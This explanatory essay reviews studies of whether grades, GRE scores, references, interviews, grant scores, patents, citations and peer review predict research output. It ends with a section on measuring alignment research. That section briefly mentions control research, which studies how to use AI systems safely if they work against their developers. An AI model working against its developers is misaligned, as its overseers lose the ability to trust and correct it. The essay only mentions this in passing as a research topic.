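*Predictors of Student Productivity in Biomedical Graduate School Applications* (Hall, O'Connell and Cook, 2017) studied all 280 students who entered a biomedical doctoral programme at the University of North Carolina between 2008 and 2010, and counted the first-author papers each had published by July 2016. Students with three or more such papers and students with none had about the same undergraduate grades, months of research experience and scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a standardised test for applicants to graduate programmes. Professors' ratings after half-hour interviews were also similar for the two groups.

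References did better. Three referees rated each applicant from "below average" to "exceptional". The 78 students with the best average ratings wrote an average of 1.92 first-author papers, compared with about 1.1 for the 100 with the weakest. Hall and colleagues tested seven parts of the application, and if none of them predicted anything, at least one would show a result this strong by luck only about 4% of the time. The ratings did not predict who would finish the doctorate or how long it would take.

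*The Limitations of the GRE in Predicting Success in Biomedical Graduate School* (Moneta-Koehler, Brown and colleagues, 2017) examined 683 students who began graduate study at Vanderbilt University between 2003 and 2011. It had complete application data for 495 of them and publication counts for 271. GRE scores predicted first-semester grades, but not first-author papers or who would finish. Students whose undergraduate grades were one standard deviation higher were 5 percentage points more likely to finish, but they did not publish more.

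*What Does Performance in Graduate School Predict?* (Athey, Katz and colleagues, 2007) followed 1,029 economics students who entered Chicago, Harvard, MIT, Princeton and Stanford in the 1990s. It tracked their first jobs, not their publications. First-year grades were the best predictor. Students who ranked 20 percentiles higher in both microeconomics and macroeconomics were 9.5 percentage points more likely to start at a top-20 department, where about a fifth of all the students started. The admissions committee's ranking predicted first-year grades but not jobs. No model explained more than 12% of the variation in jobs.

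| Information about the student | North Carolina: predicts papers? | Vanderbilt: predicts papers? | Five economics departments: predicts first job? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRE scores | No | No | Weakly, but not once first-year grades are known |
| Undergraduate grades | No | No | Not studied |
| Months of research | No | Not studied | Not studied |
| Referees' ratings | Yes | Not studied | Not studied |
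| Interviews | No | Not studied | Not studied |
| Committee's ranking | Not studied | Not studied | No |
| First-year doctoral grades | Not studied | Not studied | Yes |

### What selection hides

The students in these studies had all won places on selective programmes. North Carolina received about 1,300 applications a year for a class of about 85. In the economics departments, three quarters of the students had scored above the 90th percentile on the mathematical part of the GRE. Because admitted students' scores vary less than applicants' scores do (range restriction), the studies make test scores look less useful than they would be for choosing among all applicants.

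The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Scale test scores and later output so that each has a standard deviation of 1 among applicants, and call the correlation between them *r*. The part of output that the test predicts has a variance of *r*², and the remainder has a variance of 1 − *r*². Now suppose that the spread of scores among admitted students is only *u* times the spread among applicants. The predictable part shrinks to *r*²*u*², but the remainder stays the same. The correlation among admitted students is then:

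*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 + *r*²(*u*² − 1))

A programme that admitted the top 30% of its applicants purely on their test scores would have a *u* of about 0.5. With *r* = 0.5, the observed correlation would then be about 0.28.

| Spread among students, relative to applicants (*u*) | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.5 | Observed correlation if the true one is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
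| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.08 |

This shrinkage alone could hide a modest relationship but probably not a strong one. At Vanderbilt, the correlation between quantitative GRE scores and papers was close to zero. With 271 students, a true correlation of up to about 0.15 could have been missed by chance. If *u* was 0.5, that corresponds to a correlation of at most about 0.3 among applicants.

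But the formula assumes that committees select on the test alone, whereas in practice they let strength in one area make up for weakness in another. Suppose a committee marks test scores and references out of ten, and later output depends equally on both. It admits everyone with a total of at least 14, and most of those admitted score close to 14. A student with 5 for the test and 9 for references will then do about as well as one with the reverse. So neither mark predicts output among the admitted students, although both predict it among the applicants.

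Selection of this kind can reduce a real correlation to zero. Vanderbilt's committee expected applicants with low GRE scores to excel in some other part of the application, and Athey and colleagues suspect that the same practice explains their weak results for the GRE. *Can the GRE predict valued outcomes?* (2022) objects that studies of highly selective programmes, including Vanderbilt's, cannot show how students with poor scores would have done. By the same logic, if something still predicts output among admitted students, the committee probably gave it too little weight. North Carolina's committee may therefore have given too little weight to the referees' ratings.

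One way around the problem is to follow everyone who applied. In *The Search for Economics Talent*, Grove and Wu (2007) traced all 344 people who applied to one top-five economics department in 1989, wherever they ended up. Seventeen years later, 226 had a doctorate. Among the 174 with complete files, 70% had published at least one journal article. Applicants who scored 50 points higher on the quantitative GRE, which then ran from 200 to 800, were 7 percentage points more likely to publish. Those the committee rated one standard deviation higher were 15 percentage points more likely to publish and 9 percentage points more likely to have a paper in one of four leading journals.

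Krueger and Wu (1998), in *Forecasting Successful Economics Graduate Students*, had already found that GRE scores, referees and committee ratings predicted applicants' first jobs. Athey and colleagues, who studied only people who had enrolled, found that the committee's ranking did not. Range restriction would produce this difference. But highly rated applicants also got into better departments, which may have helped their careers, so the committee's ratings could have caused some of the success they seemed to predict.

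Range restriction can't explain every null result. *The GRE over the entire range of scores lacks predictive ability* (Sealy, Saunders and colleagues, 2019) covers a separate Vanderbilt programme for students from under-represented groups, which collected GRE scores but ignored them in admissions. Scores ranged from the 1st to the 91st percentile but had no association with success. But a single programme may have too few students to reveal a modest relationship. With 50 students, a true correlation of 0.3 would miss statistical significance more than 40% of the time.

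The result for research experience is also hard to attribute to range restriction. The North Carolina students averaged 18 months of experience, with a standard deviation of 17, so their experience varied widely. But nearly all of them had done some research, so the study can't show whether complete beginners do worse.

The quantitative GRE may matter more in economics because economics is more mathematical than laboratory biology. The evidence gives economics departments some reason to use the test, but it gives biomedical departments very little.

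### What referees know

Hall and colleagues suggest that references worked because the referees had watched the applicants do research. A supervisor who has worked with a student for a year has seen whether the student notices mistakes and keeps going when an experiment fails, which an interviewer doesn't see in half an hour.

A larger dataset from economics supports this. In *Subjective Evaluations and Stratification in Graduate Education*, Bai, Esche and colleagues (2022) analysed 6,320 applications to a leading doctoral programme. They combined referees' ratings and the wording of their letters into one score, and GRE results into another. Both scores were related to getting a post at a top-ten department five or six years later. Once they adjusted for the rank of the doctoral programme each person attended, only the referees' score was still related to getting such a post.

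Referees who wrote for several applicants were more useful than others. They were less inclined to give everyone top marks, and their ratings followed applicants' test scores more closely. They also tended to be more productive researchers. This may help to explain why, in Grove and Wu's data, applicants with a letter from a well-known economist were 23 percentage points more likely to publish than similar applicants whose referees were not active researchers. Grove and Wu knew who the referees were but not what they had written, so the gap could also exist because well-known economists agreed to write only for the best students, or helped them later.

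Relying on familiar referees can exclude good people. In Grove and Wu's data, 42% of applicants with American degrees had a well-known or active economist as a referee, compared with 16% of those with foreign degrees. Among applicants who later published in the four leading journals, the shares were 80% and 20%. An American committee that required a letter from such a referee would therefore have rejected most of the foreign-educated applicants who later published in those journals.

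Letters may also favour some groups over others. Bai and colleagues describe a study of 1,224 references for postdoctoral posts in the earth sciences, in which women were half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter rather than a good one. This gap alone doesn't prove bias, because the applicants may have differed in other ways, but it is a reason to ask referees for specific examples of what the applicant did.

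The evidence suggests that a researcher's undergraduate university, like their doctoral university, predicts jobs better than output. Grove and Wu found that a prestigious first degree did not predict publishing. In Athey and colleagues' data, graduates of leading universities were 12 percentage points more likely to start their careers at a top-20 department than other students with the same first-year grades.

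### Grant panels

Funders usually ask a panel of researchers to score proposals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) then funds them in order of score until the year's budget runs out (Boston University, *Does Peer Review Really Work?*). *Big names or big ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015), the largest study of whether these scores predict results, examined more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008.

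Grants with better scores led to more highly cited work. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, even after Li and Agha adjusted for the applicant's publications, previous grants, institution and career stage. The panels had therefore noticed something that was not in the applicant's record. Lars Lefgren, an economist who was not involved in the study, says in Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* that the results suggest reviewers "do on average have a clue".

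Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants that had scored in the best 20 percentiles, because panels now have to choose among proposals of about that standard. Within this group, scores accounted for only about 1% of the variation in productivity. *Research Funding* (2016) uses this result to argue for awarding some grants by lottery, and adds that two smaller NIH studies had also found little predictive power.

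Both results can be right, because an average difference of 15% is little help in predicting how an individual grant will do. Range restriction also lowers the correlation. The best 20 percentiles cover a fifth of the full range, so *u* is about 0.2. If scores and productivity correlated at 0.45 across all proposals, the formula would give a correlation of only 0.10 within the top fifth, which is about what Fang and colleagues found. Nobody can check the 0.45, because the NIH did not fund most of the weaker proposals. But panels might be fairly good at rejecting weak proposals and still be almost unable to rank the strong ones.

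Selection for early-career fellowships comes closer to judging promise, because the applicants have shorter records. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* (2026) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for UK medical research awards. The winners later received more research income, but overall their academic output did not differ in other ways. Among women, winners gained more citations and influence than unsuccessful applicants, but this result needs confirmation because it comes from one subgroup.

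### Just above and just below the line

The funding cut-off can serve as a natural experiment because an applicant just above it and one just below it are almost equally good, and one reviewer's mood could have reversed their places.

Bol and colleagues used this method in 2018 to study early-career researchers applying for grants in the Netherlands. Applicants just above the funding line later accumulated more than twice as much funding as those just below it, according to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025). The gap arose because winners had more resources to put into further applications and some losers stopped applying. This is strong evidence of cumulative advantage in funding, because the two groups were about equally good to begin with.

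Wang, Jones and Wang (2019) made a similar comparison among junior NIH applicants in *Early-career setback and future career impact* and seem to have found the opposite. Near-miss applicants who stayed in research later produced higher-impact work than the narrow winners.

Rejection may simply have driven out the less determined applicants. Wang, Jones and Wang conclude that this screening does not explain the whole lead. They suggest that failure may also teach lessons or spur people to work harder, while early success may make people complacent. The causal claim is weaker than the one about funding, because the cut-off makes the two groups comparable when the decision is made, but not after some applicants have left.

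The studies are compatible because they measured different things in different groups. Bol and colleagues measured funding and included applicants who had stopped competing, whereas Wang, Jones and Wang compared the work of those who carried on. Suppose that 90 of 100 narrow winners stay in research and average 40 citations a paper, while 75 of 100 narrow losers stay and average 44. The losers who stayed average more citations per paper, but if everyone who stays writes the same number of papers, the winners as a group still collect about 9% more citations.

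Someone choosing between two researchers should therefore not count a single narrow rejection against the one who carried on. Total grant income is also a poor measure of promise, because a small difference in one early score can lead to a large difference in funding.

### Interviews and work samples in ordinary hiring

There is much more evidence on hiring for ordinary jobs than for research. In 1998, Schmidt and Hunter published an influential summary of how well different selection methods predict job performance. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, argue that many of its estimates were too high because researchers had overcorrected for range restriction.

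About 80% of the underlying studies tested existing employees. Employers had seldom used the test in question to hire them, so their scores usually varied almost as much as applicants' scores. But researchers had applied large corrections for a narrowed range of scores, taken from the minority of studies that tested applicants and followed those hired. The table gives the old and new correlations with job performance. Its fourth column converts the new correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two candidates will do the job better, assuming bell-shaped distributions.

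| Method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Chance that the higher scorer performs better | In a tenth of settings, the correlation is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 64% | 0.18 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 63% | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 61% | 0.21 |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.51 | 0.31 | 60% | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | 56% | −0.01 |
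| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | 52% | −0.07 |

A structured interview asks every candidate the same planned questions and scores the answers by fixed criteria. A work sample asks candidates to do part of the job. Sackett and colleagues conclude that methods designed around a particular job tend to work better than general measures of ability or personality. They also report a newer estimate of 0.23 for mental ability. Some personnel psychologists dispute the revisions and think Sackett and colleagues now correct too little, especially for mental ability.

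North Carolina's null result rules out a strong relationship between its interviews and students' later papers, but not the weak one normally found in other jobs. Hall and colleagues describe half-hour conversations without a fixed set of questions, so a correlation of about 0.19 would be typical. The university made offers to roughly three quarters of the people it interviewed, which would lower the correlation to about 0.13. With only 142 students, a correlation that small would usually not be statistically significant. The result also provides little evidence about structured interviews.

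It is uncertain how far the general figures apply to research, because they cover overall performance across many kinds of job, whereas research output is far more unequal and may take years to judge. But the advantage of observing actual work is consistent with the evidence on references, since a referee who has supervised someone's research has in effect seen a very long work sample.

Work samples suit experienced researchers better than new doctoral students. Sackett and colleagues point out that they are not generally suitable when people will learn the necessary skills after being hired, as most new doctoral students will. An employer could reasonably ask an experienced researcher to criticise a paper, analyse a dataset or spend a few paid weeks on a small project. Such a trial can show how well someone carries out a task, but gives little evidence of whether they will choose good problems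 over the following years.

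## Do the patterns hold in young fields and outside universities?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from universities and established sciences. A young field has less for a newcomer to learn and fewer experts to compete with, so long training and a long record might matter less. Outside universities, managers often choose the projects and may keep the results private, which could change how much the employer matters and how well anyone can measure output.

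### The burden of knowledge

*The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (Jones, 2008) argues that progress makes research harder to enter. People are born knowing nothing and learn at a limited rate, so as a field accumulates knowledge, each generation must either study longer to reach the frontier or specialize in a narrower part of the field. Specialists then depend on one another. For example, the two engineers who worked out the microprocessor's architecture needed a third who knew how to turn it into a working chip.

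Jones tested the argument on American patents. Between 1975 and 1999 the average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. The average age at first patent rose by about eight months a decade. People who invented alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch technologies between patents.

Many things changed over those years, so Jones also compared technologies with one another. To measure how much knowledge lay behind a patent, he counted the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. Patents with more knowledge behind them had larger teams, and their solo inventors switched technology less often. But inventors in technologies with more accumulated knowledge were hardly any older at their first patent. The average age was about 29 in 31 of 36 technologies.

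He explains this with a model in which the cost of training is:

cost = (*b* × *D*)^ε

Here *D* is the amount of knowledge in a field, *b* is the share of it that a person learns, and ε determines how fast the cost rises. In the model, people avoid fields that require more study for the same income, so everyone ends up learning the same amount, whatever their field. Suppose that amount is 6 units. A new researcher then masters 60% of a field with 10 units of knowledge, but only 30% of a field with 20.

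On this account, newcomers to a young field may need as much training as other researchers, but that training covers more of their field, so they can work on a wider range of problems and need fewer collaborators.

The evidence on age is the weakest. Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those inventors were not a random sample. He also included only people whose first patent came between the ages of 25 and 35, which limits how far the averages could differ. Other age ranges gave similar results, though.

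### The ages of Nobel laureates

If accumulated knowledge holds young researchers back, they should do better when a field's old knowledge loses its value. Jones and Weinberg (2011) looked for this in *Age Dynamics in Scientific Creativity* by working out how old 525 Nobel laureates in physics, chemistry and medicine were when they did their prizewinning work.

| Field | Average age, work before 1905 | Average age, work after 1985 | Average age, whole period |
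|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 36.9 | 50.3 | 37.2 |
| Chemistry | 36.1 | 46.3 | 40.2 |
| Medicine | 37.6 | 45.0 | 39.9 |

Laureates in all three fields did their prizewinning work at older ages as the century went on, but in physics the ages fell before they rose. Before 1905, physicists did 60% of this work by age 40. That share peaked at 78% in 1934 and fell to 19% by 2000. The share done by age 30 peaked at 31% in 1923. The dates of both peaks are uncertain by a decade or more, but they fall around the time when physicists developed quantum mechanics.

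Werner Heisenberg nearly failed his doctoral examination at 21 because he knew little about classical electromagnetism. Two years later he developed matrix mechanics, the first complete version of quantum theory. The gap in his education evidently did little harm, because the new theory relied less on classical electromagnetism.

Citations support this explanation. Leading physics papers cited unusually recent work in the 1930s, partly because young physicists had joined the field, but individual physicists had also begun citing newer papers. A shift towards theory also contributed. Theorists did their prizewinning work 4.4 years earlier than experimenters on average, and the share of prizewinning physics that was theoretical peaked at 46% in 1933. But the age of prizewinning work fell and rose again among both theorists and experimenters, so the shift can't be the whole explanation.

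Laureates who trained longer also tended to do their prizewinning work later, by about 0.3 years for each extra year before their highest degree. This roughly fits the random-impact rule, under which a researcher's best paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in their sequence of papers. If a researcher publishes steadily until a fixed retirement age, the rule implies that starting a year later delays the best paper by half a year on average.

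The study therefore gives some support to the idea that inexperience is less of a disadvantage when a field's foundations are changing. But Jones and Weinberg say that they have not identified the causes. Physics in the 1920s was also an old science with new foundations, and Heisenberg was new to research but not to physics, so his example gives little evidence about an experienced biologist who moves into computer science.

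A sample of laureates also can't show a newcomer's chance of success, because it leaves out everyone who tried and failed. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers under 30 and 200 older ones, and six of the young and four of the old win prizes. The young win most of the prizes, but only 0.6% of them succeed, compared with 2% of the older researchers. Jones and Weinberg checked that the changing age of the scientific workforce did not explain their trends, but their check doesn't measure how many young researchers failed.

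The sample also depends on who lived long enough to win. Nobel committees honour living scientists, and *From North American hegemony to global competition for scientific leadership?* cites research showing that the average wait for a prize grew from 10 years in the 1920s to about 25 in the 2000s. With a 25-year wait, someone who does great work at 60 has to live to 85 to win. The average age at which recent laureates did their prizewinning work may therefore be too low. The average for the earliest laureates may be too low as well, because scientists who had done important work decades before the first prizes in 1901 had to survive until then.

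Even among laureates, field and date poorly predict how old an individual was when they did their prizewinning work. Differences between fields accounted for 2.5% of the variation in that age, and changes over time within fields accounted for about 12%.

### Experienced researchers who change subject

Many people who enter a new field have already done research on something else. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The pivot penalty in research*, measured what happens to the impact of researchers' work when they move away from their earlier subjects. They compared the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the author's previous papers. The size of the move is:

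pivot = 1 − (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|)

Here **a** lists how often the earlier papers cited each journal, and **b** does the same for the new paper. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, a standard measure of similarity. The pivot is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals as the earlier papers in the same proportions, and 1 if they have no cited journals in common. Suppose a researcher's earlier papers cited a physics journal 40 times and a statistics journal 30 times, and the new paper cites the statistics journal 15 times and a biology journal 20 times. The fraction is (30 × 15) / (50 × 25) = 0.36, so the pivot is 0.64.

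Hill and colleagues found that papers' impact fell steeply the further researchers moved from their previous work. They call this the pivot penalty. It appeared in nearly every field of science and in patents, at all career stages, and it grew over five decades. The burden of knowledge would predict this, since a field with more accumulated knowledge takes more work to enter.

However, researchers often change subject because their previous work was going badly, so in a simple comparison, lower impact after a move might reflect an existing problem rather than the move itself. COVID-19 allowed a better test because it gave researchers in every field a reason to change subject at the same time. Many moved far from their earlier work, and the further they moved, the less impact their COVID-19 papers had.

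The virus was new to everyone, but a virologist's existing knowledge was much more useful than an economist's. So even when a subject is new, some newcomers start with an advantage. The economists may still have been right to move despite the penalty, because a paper on an urgent subject could be more useful than another paper on the author's old subject, even if it had less impact than a virologist's.

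Established scientists who change subject lose expertise, contacts and reputation. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that even applicants to doctoral programmes, who have little of these to lose, did worse in admissions if they were changing discipline. A recommendation letter from someone who had published in the new discipline seemed to remove about three quarters of the disadvantage. The letter may have reassured the committee, or the applicants who could get one may already have known more about the discipline.

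Students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate than other students, and no more likely to achieve exceptional publication or citation records. This is some evidence that the committees' doubts were justified. If committees had held these applicants to a higher standard without good reason, those admitted should have done better than their classmates. But the students who changed discipline may also have struggled because programmes designed for students from the same discipline gave them too little help.

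### What happens when a leading scientist dies

Established researchers can also make a field hard to enter. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied this using the premature deaths of eminent life scientists. Such a death is usually unrelated to how promising the scientist's subfield is, so it works as a natural experiment.

Azoulay and colleagues defined the fields of these 452 scientists by the intellectual links between papers rather than by who had worked with whom, and compared them with similar fields whose leaders had not died. After a death, the scientist's collaborators published much less in the field, while everyone else published 8.6% more on average in the working paper. The additional papers drew on different earlier research, were unusually likely to be highly cited, and were more likely to come from people new to the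 field.

Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders are reluctant to challenge a living leader, and that star scientists keep control of their fields somewhat too long. Even after a star died, outsiders moved only into subfields that were less hostile to outside ideas, and a shortage of money or contacts could also keep them out.

Outsiders did well in this study but badly in Hill and colleagues' because the two studies measured different things. The pivot penalty is an average over everyone who moves. The outsiders who entered after a death chose when to enter, and those with the most promising ideas had the most reason to do so. Many may also have come from neighbouring subfields, which Hill and colleagues would count as a small move. So the results don't suggest that a randomly chosen outsider would do better than an insider.

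A young field may be easier to enter because it has no long-established leaders. But it could be just as closed as an old one if a few people control most of its jobs and money.

### Inventors and their employers

Companies publish much less of their research than universities do, so most large studies of industrial researchers use patents. *Are Inventors or Firms the Engines of Innovation?* (Bhaskarabhatla, Cabral and colleagues, 2020) uses 37 years of American patents to estimate how much of the difference in output comes from inventors and how much from their employers. The data covered over 700,000 inventors at 2,500 listed companies, according to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*.

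A firm with many patents might have good inventors or might help ordinary inventors do well. We can separate these two explanations only because some inventors change employers, as in this hypothetical example.

| Inventor | Patents a year at firm X | Patents a year at firm Y |
|---|---|---|
| A, who moves from X to Y | 3 | 2 |
| B, who stays at X | 5 | – |
| C, who stays at Y | – | 4 |

If inventor A produces one fewer patent a year after moving from firm X to firm Y, that suggests X adds one more patent a year than Y. If B, who works at X, produces one more patent a year than C, who works at Y, the firms account for the whole difference, so B and C are equally good. The real calculation does this for many firms and movers at once, splitting each person's output into an inventor's part, a firm's part and a remainder. Economists use essentially the same method to split professors' pay between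 the person and the university.

Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues estimated that inventors' skills and knowledge explain 5 to 10 times as much of the variation in output as firms' capabilities do. In Shockley's laboratory records, some people published fifty times as fast as others, which also suggests that industrial researchers differ widely in output.

But shares of variance understate how much firms matter, because variance is the square of the standard deviation. If the inventors' share is 5 to 10 times the firms' share, the standard deviation between inventors is only about 2.2 to 3.2 times the one between firms. Moving from an average firm to one that is a standard deviation better would therefore raise output about a third to nearly half as much as replacing an average inventor with one who is a standard deviation better.

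The method can also overstate how much inventors matter. It estimates a separate figure for each inventor, often from only a few patents, so the figure partly reflects luck. Estimates for firms with few movers have a similar problem.

This could also affect the study's finding that talented inventors tend to join firms with weak capabilities of their own, provided they have talented colleagues there. If a few inventors happen to have good years after joining a firm, the method rates the firm too highly and gives its other inventors too little credit for their patents. Such errors make good inventors appear to work at weak firms, even if people choose their employers at random.

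The estimates also assume that people don't change employer because their output is about to change. If an inventor moved to a large company to do less research and more management, the resulting fall in patents would look like an effect of working at that company.

### Comparing firms with universities

Way and colleagues found that professors' output depended more on where they worked than on where they trained. The workplace seemed to raise average output, but the professor at the more prestigious department published more in only 57% of matched pairs. Most of the variation was therefore between individuals, as it was among inventors, so the finding conflicts much less with the evidence on inventors than it appears to.

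Evidence from companies also shows that the employer can matter. *Where Have All the Creative Talents Gone?* combined employment records with patent data for over 760,000 American inventors. Those who joined an established company earned 12.6% more than those who joined a young firm, but their innovative output fell by 6 to 11% relative to the other group's. The inventors' ages and occupations did not explain the difference, though the kind of work they wanted to do might partly explain it.

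Where companies and universities differ, one possible reason is that they employ different kinds of researchers. Guccione and Roldan-Blanco (2026), in *Economic Growth when Knowledge is Concentrated*, find that inventors at companies facing strong competition tend to be more productive than those in industries dominated by a few firms. A company facing strong competition may therefore have many patents because of whom it hires. Following people as they change employers corrects for this as long as their ability stays the same. Matching professors on their early records, as Way and colleagues did, is a weaker correction because those records are short.

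The companies in Bhaskarabhatla and colleagues' data may also differ less from one another than university departments do. All of them were listed on a stock exchange, and most could presumably afford equipment and technicians, whereas some departments have many doctoral students and others have none. If the study had included small start-ups and charities, the employer might have mattered more.

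Patent counts also depend on how much a company keeps secret. Suppose two chemists are equally inventive, but one works for a company that patents every new compound and the other for a company that keeps its methods secret. The first may have ten patents and the second none. If they swapped jobs, their patent counts would swap too, and anyone using the method would wrongly conclude that the first company was better at inventing, when it was only more willing to file patents.

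Secrecy can also distort the part of patent output attributed to the inventor. Companies tend to patent products that competitors could copy and to keep manufacturing processes secret. A chemist who specialises in processes will have few patents at any company, so the method will attribute the low count to the chemist. Some of the large differences between inventors may therefore reflect the kind of work they do.

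A patent is also a legal claim to an invention, so a company may patent a minor improvement with commercial value but not an important result that it can't sell. The people named on a patent may have contributed very unequally, and a laboratory head who is named on many patents at one company may be named on just as many at the next. Patent counts would then make output look like a trait of the inventor, when part of it comes from the seniority of the inventor's job.

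## Can good alignment research be measured?

Counts of alignment papers, like counts of patents, miss a lot of important work. Alignment researchers also publish reports on company websites, post arguments and early results on forums such as LessWrong, and build software and evaluations (tests of how an AI system behaves). Companies also keep some findings private.

One project can appear in several forms. *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, summarizes a longer report on another of the company's sites. The project also produced a research paper and a free software package, so someone counting outputs could record one or four.

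### The size of the field

Estimates of the field's size depend heavily on what counts as safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory's page *AI safety* counts 11,829 English-language articles by authors at American organisations from 2019 to 2024. It puts these at 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, an analysis posted on LessWrong, used a narrower definition and covered only three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). An AI model classified every paper accepted there since 2019 from its title and abstract, and labeled 2,328 as safety research.

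| Year | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 8.3% |

The largest topic, with 657 papers, was interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Only nine papers were about control, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they are working against their developers. Some control research may have been counted in neighbouring categories such as monitoring, and much safety work never goes to these conferences, according to the analysis.

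An informal headcount for 2025 found about 600 full-time-equivalent staff at organisations doing technical safety research, twice as many as in 2022. Roughly a fifth worked in university groups, a quarter in companies and most of the rest in non-profits. These figures leave out many academics who work on safety without describing themselves that way. That is a serious gap, because only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available full texts had a clear link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with five of nine in 2019.

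The ranking of organisations also depends on how credit is divided. MATS, a training programme that pairs newcomers with mentors, led 48 of the conference papers, and Google DeepMind led 42. But Google DeepMind had at least one author on 107 of them, because its staff often contribute to projects that other people lead.

### Citations

Studies of impact often count a paper's citations after ten years. None of the conference papers is that old, and three quarters appeared in 2025 or 2026.

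Counting citations over shorter periods favours topics that are growing quickly. Suppose one topic had 100 papers last year and has 300 this year, while another had ten papers in both years. If every new paper cites five of last year's papers on its own topic, last year's papers average 15 citations in the first topic and five in the second, regardless of their quality.

This may partly explain why AI safety articles are cited more than other AI articles, an average of 28 times compared with 16, according to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*. The safety average is also a poor benchmark for someone working on a narrow alignment problem, because ETO defines safety broadly.

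Company researchers have a large advantage in citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI companies with six American universities. The sample included 795 safety and reliability papers from the universities and 383 from the companies, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the universities. Across all research on generative AI, after dividing credit among institutions, the companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22.

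Company papers might be better, but their authors also have access to models and usage data that outsiders lack, and a well-known employer attracts readers. Publication data are also incomplete. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, one of the main databases for studying careers, so they collected them from the company's website. Anyone who relied on OpenAlex alone would have badly underestimated the output of Anthropic's researchers.

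Citations can miss the most useful safety work. A company might fix a model before release because of an evaluation that no one writes a paper about. A report that a promising method fails could save other teams months, but they might have no reason to cite it. Conversely, a training method that makes chatbots more obedient may collect thousands of citations from people building products, whether or not it makes future systems safer.

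### Two committees, the same papers

Peer review gives a verdict much sooner than citations do. The best evidence on its consistency in machine learning comes from two experiments at NeurIPS, in which organisers sent about a tenth of submissions to two separate committees. Results for alignment papers were not reported separately.

Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment in 2014 and revisited it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues reported the second, from 2021, in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023).

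| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two committees | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 43 (26%) | 203 (23%) |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The random figures assume that each committee accepts a share *p* of papers at random, so the committees disagree on 2*p*(1 − *p*) of them. With *p* = 0.227, as in 2021, that is 35.1%. The real committees disagreed less often than this, but about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had repeated the process.

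The 23% disagreement rate counts 118 papers as agreements even though their authors withdrew them after seeing the reviews. Without those papers, the rate is 27%. Many of the disagreements were over borderline papers. If a paper counts as agreed whenever one committee had marked its decision as close enough to go the other way, the rate for all 882 papers falls to 16%. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite decisions.

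The two committees agreed even less on which papers were the best. One would have chosen 29 for special presentations and the other 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Beygelzimer and colleagues conclude that a more selective conference would probably be more arbitrary.

To find out why reviewers disagree, Cortes and Lawrence removed each reviewer's general tendency to be harsh or generous, then split the scores into a part that reviewers shared and a part specific to each reviewer. The two parts had almost equal variances, 1.28 and 1.27, so about half of the remaining variation came from individual reviewers' opinions.

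Averaging the scores of three independent reviewers should raise reliability to 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/3), or 0.75, but the two committees' average scores correlated at only 0.55. Reviewers on the same committee may have influenced one another when they discussed a paper, which would have made their opinions look more widely shared than they were.

### Did the scores predict citations?

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the citations of all 414 accepted papers. Reviewers' quality scores had essentially no correlation with the logarithm of citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, for which the correlation was 0.22. They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers but poor at identifying strong ones.

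Range restriction explains some of this contrast. The accepted papers were roughly the top quarter by score, so their scores varied much less than those of all submissions. If scores followed a bell curve and alone determined acceptance, a correlation of 0.22 among the rejected papers would imply about 0.3 among all submissions and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, about two standard errors lower, so reviewers were probably worse at ranking good papers than at spotting weak ones.

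Reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations better than their quality scores did, with a correlation of 0.25 among accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear papers make reviewers more confident and are also easier to use. One rejected paper later received more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

They warn against judging individuals by their number of papers at top conferences, especially early in a career. Suppose two equally good researchers each submit four borderline papers, each with a 50% chance of acceptance. There is a 29% chance that one researcher will have at least two more papers accepted than the other.

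### Votes, adoption and expert judgement

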